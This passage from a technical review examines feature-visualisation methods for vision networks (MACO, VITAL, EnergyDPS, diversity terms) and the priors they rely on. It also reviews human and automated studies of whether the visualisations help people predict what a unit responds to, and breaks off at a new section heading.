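The idea behind MACO comes from experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO has half as many numbers to optimise and no λ to tune. It needs only two transformations, added random noise and crops covering about a quarter of the picture on average. It runs for 256 steps.

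MACO fixes the magnitude of every frequency, so it cannot produce a picture made only of fine stripes, even for a unit that detects them. Such a picture has nearly all its energy at one frequency.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on two vision transformers, ViT and FlexiViT, and on a version of ResNet50, generating images for 500 ImageNet classes. Measured by network activations, MACO's images were closer to photographs of the class than the 2017 method's were. Other classifiers also recognised them more often. For the ResNet, VGG16 put 90% of MACO's images in the intended class, compared with 20% of the older method's. In a separate experiment, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and judged which one activated a class output more. Seeing MACO's images improved their choices, but seeing the 2017 method's images did not help significantly compared with seeing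 none. ViT was the hardest network to predict.

These tests all used class outputs, and MACO does less well on neurons inside a transformer. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used it to maximise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, and checked whether the classifier gave the resulting image the same class. The classes matched 92% of the time for ResNet-50 but only 11% for a ViT. When they maximised six latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, the match rate rose to 99% for the ViT and fell to 83% for ResNet-50. The regulariser was the same throughout, so at least some of the trouble with transformers comes from the choice of unit.

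### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real pictures. For a class output, they take 50 random training photographs of the class as references. For a neuron or channel inside the network, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most.

For every channel in several layers, the program sorts the picture's activations at all grid positions from lowest to highest. It does the same for each reference, averages the references' sorted lists, and changes the picture to reduce the squared difference between its list and that average. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and the references typically give activations of 0, 0, 0 and 9 at four positions. Activation maximisation would favour 9, 9, 9 and 9, a picture covered with eyes. VITAL penalises that picture but not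 one with a single eye, wherever it is.

The reference images also contain irrelevant things, such as the grass behind an animal. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. It also uses jitter and small penalties on total variation and length.

Görgün and colleagues compared methods on three convolutional networks and two large vision transformers. ResNet50 assigned VITAL's class images to the right class 99.9% of the time, compared with 29% for MACO's and 21% for those from the 2017 method. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to descriptions, recognised 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The weaker of the two transformers classified 90% of VITAL's images correctly, and some classes, such as scorpion and water snake, were hardly visible. VITAL also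 did better in a study with 58 people and in a smaller one, with 42 people, that used the hidden-parts task. In the smaller study, people chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL for units inside ResNet50, against 89% with MACO, but only nine such units were tested.

Their measurements also suggest that optimised images do not always activate a unit more than photographs can. Across 90 inner units of ResNet50, images from MACO and from the 2017 method activated the target unit less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated it most, while VITAL's images activated it slightly more. A heavily regularised image may therefore be unnatural without activating the unit more than photographs do.

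### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues replace the single best picture with a probability distribution over pictures. They start from the distribution of natural images, *p*(*x*), and tilt it towards those that activate the unit:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*f*(*x*))

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the weight given to activation. Among all distributions with a given average activation, this one differs least from *p*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

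To see the effect of the tilt, suppose 99% of natural images leave a unit at 0, while 1% show what it detects and activate it to 5. With β = 1, the second group has a weight of 0.01 × exp(5) ≈ 1.48 and the first has 0.99, so 60% of the samples will show what the unit detects. Suppose there are also noise patterns that activate the unit to 20 but have a natural probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Plain maximisation would always choose the noise, but with β = 1 the noise has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and almost never appears. With β = 2, its weight rises to 235, more than that of all the other images together. Activation and naturalness still conflict under the tilt, and β sets the balance between them.

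The method EnergyDPS draws samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished picture will look like, runs the network under study on that estimate, and moves the picture slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, that they had trained on a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. They did not test a vision transformer. They adjusted each method to reach similar activations, then had four people and two language models rate how clearly the images in sets of four shared a meaning. On a scale from 1 to 4, the people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. EnergyDPS also scored better on automatic measures of image quality, as expected, because it uses a generator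 of realistic images. The ratings are better evidence, but the raters judged whether the images made sense together, not whether their shared meaning accurately described the unit. EnergyDPS is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

### How much of the picture comes from the unit?

A strong prior, meaning a strong assumption about what pictures look like, produces a more natural image, but part of what the image shows may come from the prior rather than the unit. *Feature Visualization* raises this concern about learned priors. A researcher can test for it by changing either the unit or the prior while keeping the other fixed.

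Nguyen and colleagues tested the prior's influence by changing the units being visualised while keeping the generator the same. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. One network's copies had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, yet for the altered classes it produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, so the prior had not simply made every image look normal. However, the alterations were large and the generator was evidently able to draw them. The test therefore provides little evidence about subtler preferences, or about ones that lie outside the generator's range.

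Görgün and colleagues kept the unit and changed the prior, by adding photographs from other classes to VITAL's references for ResNet50.

| Wrong photographs added | Images that ResNet50 puts in the right class | Images that CLIP recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

They present this as a sign of robustness, since even the worst row is well ahead of older methods. The result also shows how much the references contribute. ResNet50 was the network in every row and accepted nearly all the images, but they became much harder for another model to recognise. The references must therefore have added something to the images' appearance that made little difference to the class output. Relevance weighting provides similar evidence. VITAL normally makes class images without it, and its picture for "agaric" then shows a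 whole mushroom. With the weighting, little more than the cap and its colour remains. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the whole mushroom is easier for people to understand, while the partial one is closer to what the network uses.

Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that researchers introduce a further bias when they develop these methods, because they adjust a procedure, look at the images and keep the change if the images make more sense. Nguyen and colleagues report trying random settings and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. Images selected in this way can suggest what a unit does, but they are weak evidence that units in general detect things people can understand, because the selection favours images that seem to show this.

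The usual defence of adding a prior is that no method can do without one. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising *f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to exp(*f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)), so every penalty is an assumption about which pictures are likely. Even plain optimisation makes a choice, because the steepest direction depends on how we measure distance between pictures, and nothing about the unit requires us to measure it pixel by pixel. When we search a dataset instead, the dataset serves as the prior.

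This defence seems right, but it does not make all priors equally good. Readers can expect a total variation penalty to remove edges and can allow for that, but it is much harder to predict what a generator trained on a million photographs will add. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. That is reasonable with a weak prior, but their generator had learned from photographs in which mowers usually stand on grass, so it may have added the grass itself. Their comparison with an older method that used handwritten rules is more reassuring, because the two methods often led to the same conclusion about what a hidden neuron detects, and a pattern that appears under very different priors is less likely to come from either of them.

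Two priors can agree and still mislead if both exclude the same thing. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs, especially if the network relies on a spurious cue. Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that looks unnatural but influences the model.

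## What does the single strongest input leave out?

Even with a perfect prior, a search for the strongest input returns one picture, and many units respond to more kinds of input than one picture can show. For example, a hypothetical unit might have an activation of 1.0 for cats, 0.9 for cars, 0.4 for other furry things and 0 for everything else. Its strongest input is a cat. But in a dataset of 10,000 photographs, with 100 of cats, 900 of cars and 3,000 of other furry things, cars would cause 90% of the activations above 0.8. Other furry things would account for 57% of the unit's total activation, cars for 38% and cats for 5%.

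The top photographs would not correct the impression that this is a cat detector, because the top 100 are all cats. (A real unit's activations vary within each group, so a few cars would probably outrank some of the cats.)

The cat picture leaves out the cars, which have nothing to do with cats, and the fur, which activates the unit only moderately. It probably also leaves out most of the ways a cat can look. Researchers call the different-looking kinds of input that activate one unit its facets. The term usually refers to versions of a single idea, such as a cat's face and a cat seen from behind.

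### Facets

In layer 4a of GoogLeNet, the ordinary optimised image for unit 143 contains eyes and edges that curve downwards, so the unit looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) then optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but the texture of fur remained, suggesting that the unit detects that texture. Photographs broadly supported this reading, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

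The first image did activate the unit strongly. But an optimised image shows a combination that is enough for a high activation, without showing which parts of it are necessary. Similarly, unit 9 of layer 5a responds to many kinds of ball, and one picture cannot show the full range.

Repeating the search from different noise may not reveal what a single image leaves out. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using two types of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and tilt only if the bright stripes fall in the right place, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum however the stripes shift, but it is slightly higher at one position than at the others.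 Activation maximisation tends to find that position, so it produces the same kind of picture for both cells and misses the difference between them. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on the model cell, four ended at the same best image.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

One remedy is to start each search near a different facet. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) used clusters of training images to visualise two styles of a class, such as "orange" or "pool table". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, extended the idea to any number of facets. For a class output, their procedure is:

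1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network, and record the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. Compress each list of activations to two numbers, so that photographs the network treats similarly lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry average instead of from noise.

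For "grocery store", this gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", it gave red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. An ordinary search has to mix these in one image or pick one. Nguyen and colleagues blame the mixing for the odd colours and disconnected fragments in earlier images.

The procedure also works on units inside the network, using the 1,000 of 50,000 validation images that most activate a unit instead of the images in a class. In a version of the classifier AlexNet, units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, at first in rotation or colour and, in later layers, in the number and kind of objects.

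The search seems to do more than sharpen the photographs it starts from. Nguyen and colleagues started it from blends of two photographs from different clusters, mixed in varying proportions. It usually settled on one facet or the other and redrew the details, for instance by changing the number of ostriches. The starting image therefore seems to determine the general layout but not the content. Nguyen and colleagues could not say exactly why averages work so well as starting images.

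Some facets never appear. A search that started from a stuffed pepper ended with a whole one, and for one unit inside the network, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers, being more common, may have a larger basin of attraction, meaning that the search reaches them from more starting points. The first explanation would be a discovery about the network and the second a defect of the method, but the picture looks the same either way. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit has ten facets.

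### Rewarding a batch of images for being different

*Feature Visualization* takes a simpler approach that needs no photographs. It optimises a batch of images together and adds a diversity term to the objective:

maximise Σₐ *f*(*x*ₐ) − λ Σₐ Σ_{*b*≠*a*} cos(*G*ₐ, *G*_b)

Here *x*ₐ is one image in the batch, λ sets the strength of the term, and *G*ₐ is the image's Gram matrix, a table borrowed from software that copies the style of paintings. Its entry for channels *i* and *j* is

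*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ over positions of (activation of *i*) × (activation of *j*)

The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. To compare two images, the method writes each image's table as a list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions.

A layer with two channels and two positions shows what this measures. In image A, both channels have an activation of 1 at the left position and 0 at the right, so all four entries of its Gram matrix are 1. In image B, the first channel is active on the left and the second on the right, so its matrix has 1 for each channel paired with itself and 0 for the two channels paired with each other. The cosine between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) is 0.71, so A and B count as partly different. Image C is A with left and right swapped. Its matrix is identical to A's, so the cosine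 is 1 and the pair gets no reward. Moving the same dog to another corner of the image therefore can't satisfy the term.

This choice is a drawback for anyone looking for complex cells, which, unlike simple cells, tolerate that sort of shift. Cadena and colleagues instead compared activations position by position, in the layer before the unit. They also rewarded increasing the smallest distance between any two images in the batch, because a sum or average can be high even when some images are duplicates. Suppose four images lie along a line at 0, 0, 9 and 9, so that only two are distinct. The average distance between pairs is 6, compared with 5 for images spaced evenly at 0, 3, 6 and 9. The smallest distance is 0 for the first batch and 3 for the second.

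*Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. An eye in one image of a diverse batch is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects eyes. The absence of eyes is more informative, as with unit 143, provided the image still activates the unit strongly. The term also doesn't favour differences that match real categories, so images for the ball unit may not separate into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Clusters of real photographs separate these kinds more naturally, though they may be less useful for predicting how the network will behave on other data.

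If λ is too large, the images stop activating the unit well, so Cadena and colleagues chose, for each unit, the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In one early layer of the classifier VGG-19, the smallest distance between images then grew at least twofold and sometimes a hundredfold. One unit, for example, responded to a dark grid on a brighter background at any position and any angle, which a single strongest image would not have shown. An untrained copy of the network gained far less diversity for the same drop in activation, so training must have produced much of this tolerance.

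### Cats, foxes and cars

Sometimes the diverse images do not share an idea. For unit 55 of layer 4e in GoogLeNet, they show cats and foxes, but also car bodies. Olah and colleagues argue that the unit is not responding to some subtle property that cat faces and cars share, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes, because the visualisations contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. They call the unit polysemantic and attribute such units to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons.

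Leaving out cars is more serious than leaving out a kind of ball. Someone who has seen only a golf ball can broaden the label to "ball" and be roughly right, but broadening "cat" does not lead to "car". The mistake also spreads when researchers trace connections between units. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

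It is not always clear whether a unit responds to one broad idea or to a mixture of several. The visualisation of one unit in the AlexNet variant looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated it most showed turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested the label "something underwater", which would make these facets of one idea. They also considered that the unit might be a mixture, or that their clusters were impure. Two other methods for tracing which parts of an image activate a unit did not settle the matter. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can therefore depend on whether somebody thinks of a phrase that covers all its inputs.

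Recent methods for unmixing such units mostly cluster real inputs instead of synthesising them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops the most activating part of each photograph, clusters the crops and proposes a separate concept for each cluster. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does something similar for language models, sampling text at several high levels of activation and having another model label each cluster. *DUNE* (2026) notes that a larger set of inputs covers a wider range of activations and may capture more of a unit's concepts. For the made-up unit, the top 100 photographs would form one cluster of cats, and the top 1,000 would add the cars but still miss the fur.

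### Moderate activations

Most ordinary inputs activate a unit moderately or hardly at all, but these activations still affect the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this effect by setting each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recording the change in accuracy and loss (the training measure of error) on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the photographs by the channel's activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest activation.

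| Photographs included | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 photographs have almost nine times their proportional share of the effect, but they are too few to account for much of it. The imbalance is greater in late layers, where the top 10% account for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer. These figures may overstate the importance of moderate activations, because setting a channel to zero also removes its usual background level, which later layers may rely on. Replacing the activation with its average would have been less disruptive, but it seems unlikely that this would make the top 15 account for much of the effect.

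The moderate range can also have a different meaning. Channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Methods that describe a channel from its top images miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each channel as a weighted list of concepts fitted to its whole range. For ResNet-50, predictions from these lists had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations on new photographs, while the best of three older methods reached 0.19. That is a clear improvement, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. (People, too, find activations harder to judge away from the extremes.)

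Optimisation is poorly suited to this range. A researcher could ask for an image that activates the made-up unit to exactly 0.4, but a faint or partial cat might do that as well as fur does, and the researcher would have no reason to prefer one to the other based on the activation alone.

Maximisation also hides whatever lowers a unit's activation, since the best image contains as little of that as possible. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in VGG-19's last convolutional stage and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. A random patch reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches that had activated the channel least reduced it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, some channels that respond to one breed of dog are suppressed by the features of a similar breed, which helps the network tell the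 two apart. Minimising a channel's activation can reveal the features that suppress it.

### Choosing a picture to show

Researchers often run a search several times and publish the image with the highest activation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give a reason to doubt this practice. TRIBE v2 is a model that uses the activations of a video network to predict the brain activity a scanner would record. They searched for still images that would maximise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, with five restarts for each. The images for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, all contained facial features, but the image with the cleanest face did not have the highest predicted activity.

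This is a small observation, and Bladon and Bent themselves judged which image looked most like a face. They had also replaced one of the five images with the clearest face their method had ever produced. But another comparison in the same work supports the observation. An optimised face image reached a predicted activity of 0.34, against 0.08 for the one photograph of a real face they tried. Allowing colour raised the score very slightly but covered the face with fine, unnatural texture, so at this level a little more activation evidently need not come from a better face.

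Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by inspecting several restarts. This avoids illegible images but favours ones that match the researcher's expectations. For unit 143, the clearest picture might well be the dog's head. For the face area, all the restarts contained facial features, which is better evidence than the clearest face among them.

The best image may also be unrepresentative for a mathematical reason. Zhou and colleagues point out that in a space with as many dimensions as an image has, the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a sequence actually tossed will almost always have about 600 heads. Drawing several samples, as EnergyDPS does, avoids this problem, although a small set can still miss rare facets.

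Which picture is representative depends on what it should represent. For the made-up unit, a cat illustrates the maximum, a car illustrates a typical strong activation, and fur illustrates the largest part of the total activation. A researcher who shows only one picture should at least state how they chose it and how strongly it activates the unit. It is better to show the picture from every restart, next to photographs from several levels of activation, even if some of the pictures are hard to read.

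## Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its visualisations?

A set of pictures explains a unit only if people can learn something from it. One way to test this is to show people the pictures and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to a photograph they have not seen. This test is stricter than asking people whether they understand the unit, because a visualisation can easily make them feel that they do.

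### Which photograph activates the unit more?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed such a test using GoogLeNet. Participants see reference images that strongly activate a channel on one side of the screen and images that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from those that activate the channel most and one from those that activate it least. Participants have to pick the one with the higher activation, even if they have no idea, which psychologists call a forced-choice task. Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time.

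The reference images were either synthetic, made by the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find them more useful.

| Reference images shown | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
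| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | 65% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to chance without any reference images, so the synthetic images helped. But people were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, people who knew about feature visualisation, or at least convolutional networks, did no better than lay people.

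Critics had suspected that published visualisations look clearer than most because researchers pick the best ones. In the first experiment, participants answered correctly slightly more often with synthetic images of hand-picked channels than with those of random channels, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had ten participants, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The experiments in the first two rows of the table used the same kind of display, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower in the second, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The benefit of synthetic images therefore seems less stable than one would expect from the 82% figure alone. Participants also disagreed about how intuitive these images were, and a few found them exhausting.

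Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs, and that if synthetic images really showed more precisely what a unit detects, they should help with photographs as well. This is a good answer for anyone choosing which images to look at, but it does not show that synthetic images contain less information about the unit, because participants who go by general appearance will match a photograph more easily with another photograph.

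### What happens when part of a photograph is hidden?

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, designed a task in which general appearance is less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made copies of it, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square of uniform colour in a different position, covering every possible position. They then showed participants the copies with the highest and lowest activation and asked which one activates the channel more.

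Both copies show the same scene, so the participant needs to know which part of it affects the activation. If a channel detects dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should lower the activation much more than covering the grass. The task therefore tests the claim in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images separate the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them.

The experiment covered 18 channels from nine layers. A different group of 50 people, recruited online, saw each kind of reference image. People chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no reference images, they chose correctly 60% of the time.

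People can beat chance without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules that ignore which channel is being studied. Always choosing the copy whose main object is less hidden gives 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied area. People who saw the synthetic images scored about four points higher than either rule.

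Carelessness does not explain the low scores, since two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The task may be hard whatever reference images people see. The square has a fixed size and often covers the important part badly, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. If people score between 60% and 70% with every kind of reference image, the experiment cannot easily detect differences between the kinds. It is good evidence that synthetic images do not give people a firm understanding of what causes an activation, but weaker evidence that photographs are just as good.

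### Are larger networks easier to understand?

GoogLeNet is small and old, and there were reasons to hope that newer networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has room to give each feature its own neuron, and networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more with people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the original forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, and others had also learned from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

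With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs in the comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored somewhat lower. With synthetic images, accuracy tended to fall as the networks became better classifiers.

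Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every network where the researchers compared the two. One of these was a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose visualisations should contain less noise. Synthetic images helped people more with that network than with an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less than photographs did.

Synthetic images depend on settings that earlier researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet, which could have put the other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore adjusted the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, so that the images reached comparable activations, but they left the rest of the method unchanged. They also could not test the largest vision model of the time, because its developers had not released its weights. Their conclusion covers models that span a roughly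 thirteenfold range of sizes and are all small by current standards.

### Photographs from below the maximum

The query images so far came from the extremes of a unit's activation, which makes the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made it harder in tests of two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 others activate it even more.

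Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test synthetic images on the harder versions of the task because people had already scored fairly low with them on the easy one. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extreme did not reliably stay predictable at lower percentiles.

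After studying nine synthetic images of what a unit responds to most, people could hardly tell a photograph at the 99th percentile of its activations from one that activates it weakly. A response at the 99th percentile would ordinarily count as strong, so this is perhaps the most damaging result for anyone who labels units from their strongest inputs.

The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to one kind of thing at its maximum activation and to another at lower activations, because the reference images would show only the first kind and the query images the second. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that the activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so they expect units to respond to the same kind of thing at every activation level.

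That reply is not fully convincing, because a smooth histogram shows how many photographs produce each activation but not what is in them. Oikarinen and Weng's channel, which responds to snowmobiles at the top of its range and to dog-like animals below, could have a histogram with a single hump. But if many units do change in this way, the failure still shows a limit of the method, because seeing the strongest inputs did not prepare people for the rest of the range.

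### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing nine networks cost at least $12,000, and asking people about every unit in hundreds of networks would cost more than $1 billion. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed "in-silico psychophysics", in which a program replaces the human participants. A year later, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel turned the forced-choice task into a score that a program can compute for any unit.

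The program compares images using DreamSim, a model of visual similarity whose developers adjusted it to agree with people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a query image *q* and a set of reference images *E*. *E*⁺ is the set of strongly activating references and *E*⁻ the set of weakly activating ones. For each query, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

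Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

If *q*⁺ is the query that really activates the unit more and *q*⁻ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

*p* = σ(α · (Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose *q*⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.3 for *q*⁺ and −0.1 for *q*⁻. The difference is 0.4, so the program gives the correct photograph a probability above 0.5. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

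Across the units that people had already judged, the program's scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80. People's accuracy on each unit was estimated from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect predictor would have reached no more than about 0.82. The researchers also used the scores to pick new units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be especially easy or hard. When they tested these units on 236 people, the results were close to the predictions.

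They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the references. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. Similarly, the average score of a single ResNet-50 jumped during the first pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy continued to improve. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complicated ones that people find harder to interpret.

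*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically measures how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they fall into several distinct groups. It compares these measures with people's opinions in user studies. The measures describe how coherent the examples look, which is not quite the same as whether someone could use the examples to predict an activation.

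### Matching by appearance and guessing by elimination

The automatic score only measures how similar pictures look, yet it predicts which units people will get right almost as well as the human data allow. The original task therefore evidently requires no more than judging visual similarity, although people may do more. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units happen to depend on colour. A participant can match blue photographs with blue photographs without finding out anything about what the network has learned.

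Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. If one of the query photographs shows corn and so do some of the weakly activating references, participants can choose the other query photograph without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so without the shortcut people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

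The difference matters for comparisons between networks. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The order reverses if scores are measured from the new baselines instead of from 50%, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 27. Subtracting the baseline assumes that elimination helps as much when the strong references are informative as when they are useless, which may not be true. Even so, rankings that depend on a few points are unreliable. The formula for the Machine Interpretability Score also uses the weak references, and the scores of the 835 networks span only 11 points, so that ranking may have the same problem.

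Elimination cannot fully explain why photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. When Borowski and colleagues ran their task without weakly activating images, photographs still did better, both with one reference image and with nine. But elimination may explain part of the gap in the full display. Three participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their choices, and a photograph of something that barely activates a unit is probably easier to recognise than a synthetic image of it.

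Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel defend the task because it closely resembles the practice of interpretability researchers, who look at strongly activating images and form an idea of the unit. This seems true, but it makes the shortcuts a concern for that practice too. High accuracy on the easy task is weak evidence that people understand a unit. Because people could also use the shortcuts on the harder task, their low accuracy there is stronger evidence that they don't.

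### Do newer visualisations change the result?

The early experiments all made their synthetic images with the same 2017 method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel defend this choice by saying that the method and dataset examples were the two best and most widely used kinds of explanation at the time. The choice was reasonable in 2023, but newer methods such as MACO and VITAL make clearer images.

Fel and colleagues found that participants did better on the hidden-parts task with MACO's images than with those from the 2017 method. They suggest that the older images had helped people less than photographs did partly because they looked unrealistic. Their experiment could not test this, because its only other condition showed people no reference images. It also covered only class outputs, which are easier to interpret than units inside a network because each has a known name.

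Görgün and colleagues also used the hidden-parts task to test VITAL, and they had no photographs for comparison either. Their participants were right 87% of the time for inner units even with the 2017 method, compared with 67% in the original hidden-parts experiment. The method was the same and the task very similar, so most of that 20-point difference must come from the network, the units or the photographs. VITAL's small lead over MACO on inner units was measured on only nine units, so another random draw could easily have made it larger or smaller.

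Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to describe class images in their own words, so participants could not answer by matching. Descriptions of VITAL's images were closer in meaning to the true class name than descriptions of the other methods' images. This shows that people can recognise what is in the picture, but not that they could predict the class score of a new photograph.

These studies give good reason to think that newer synthetic images are better than those of 2017. But neither study compared the new images with photographs, so they do not overturn the finding that photographs are at least as useful. Making that comparison on a large random sample of inner units, with query images that activate the units below their maximum, would settle much of the question. The experiment could mostly use the existing task and methods.

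### Testing something other than single neurons

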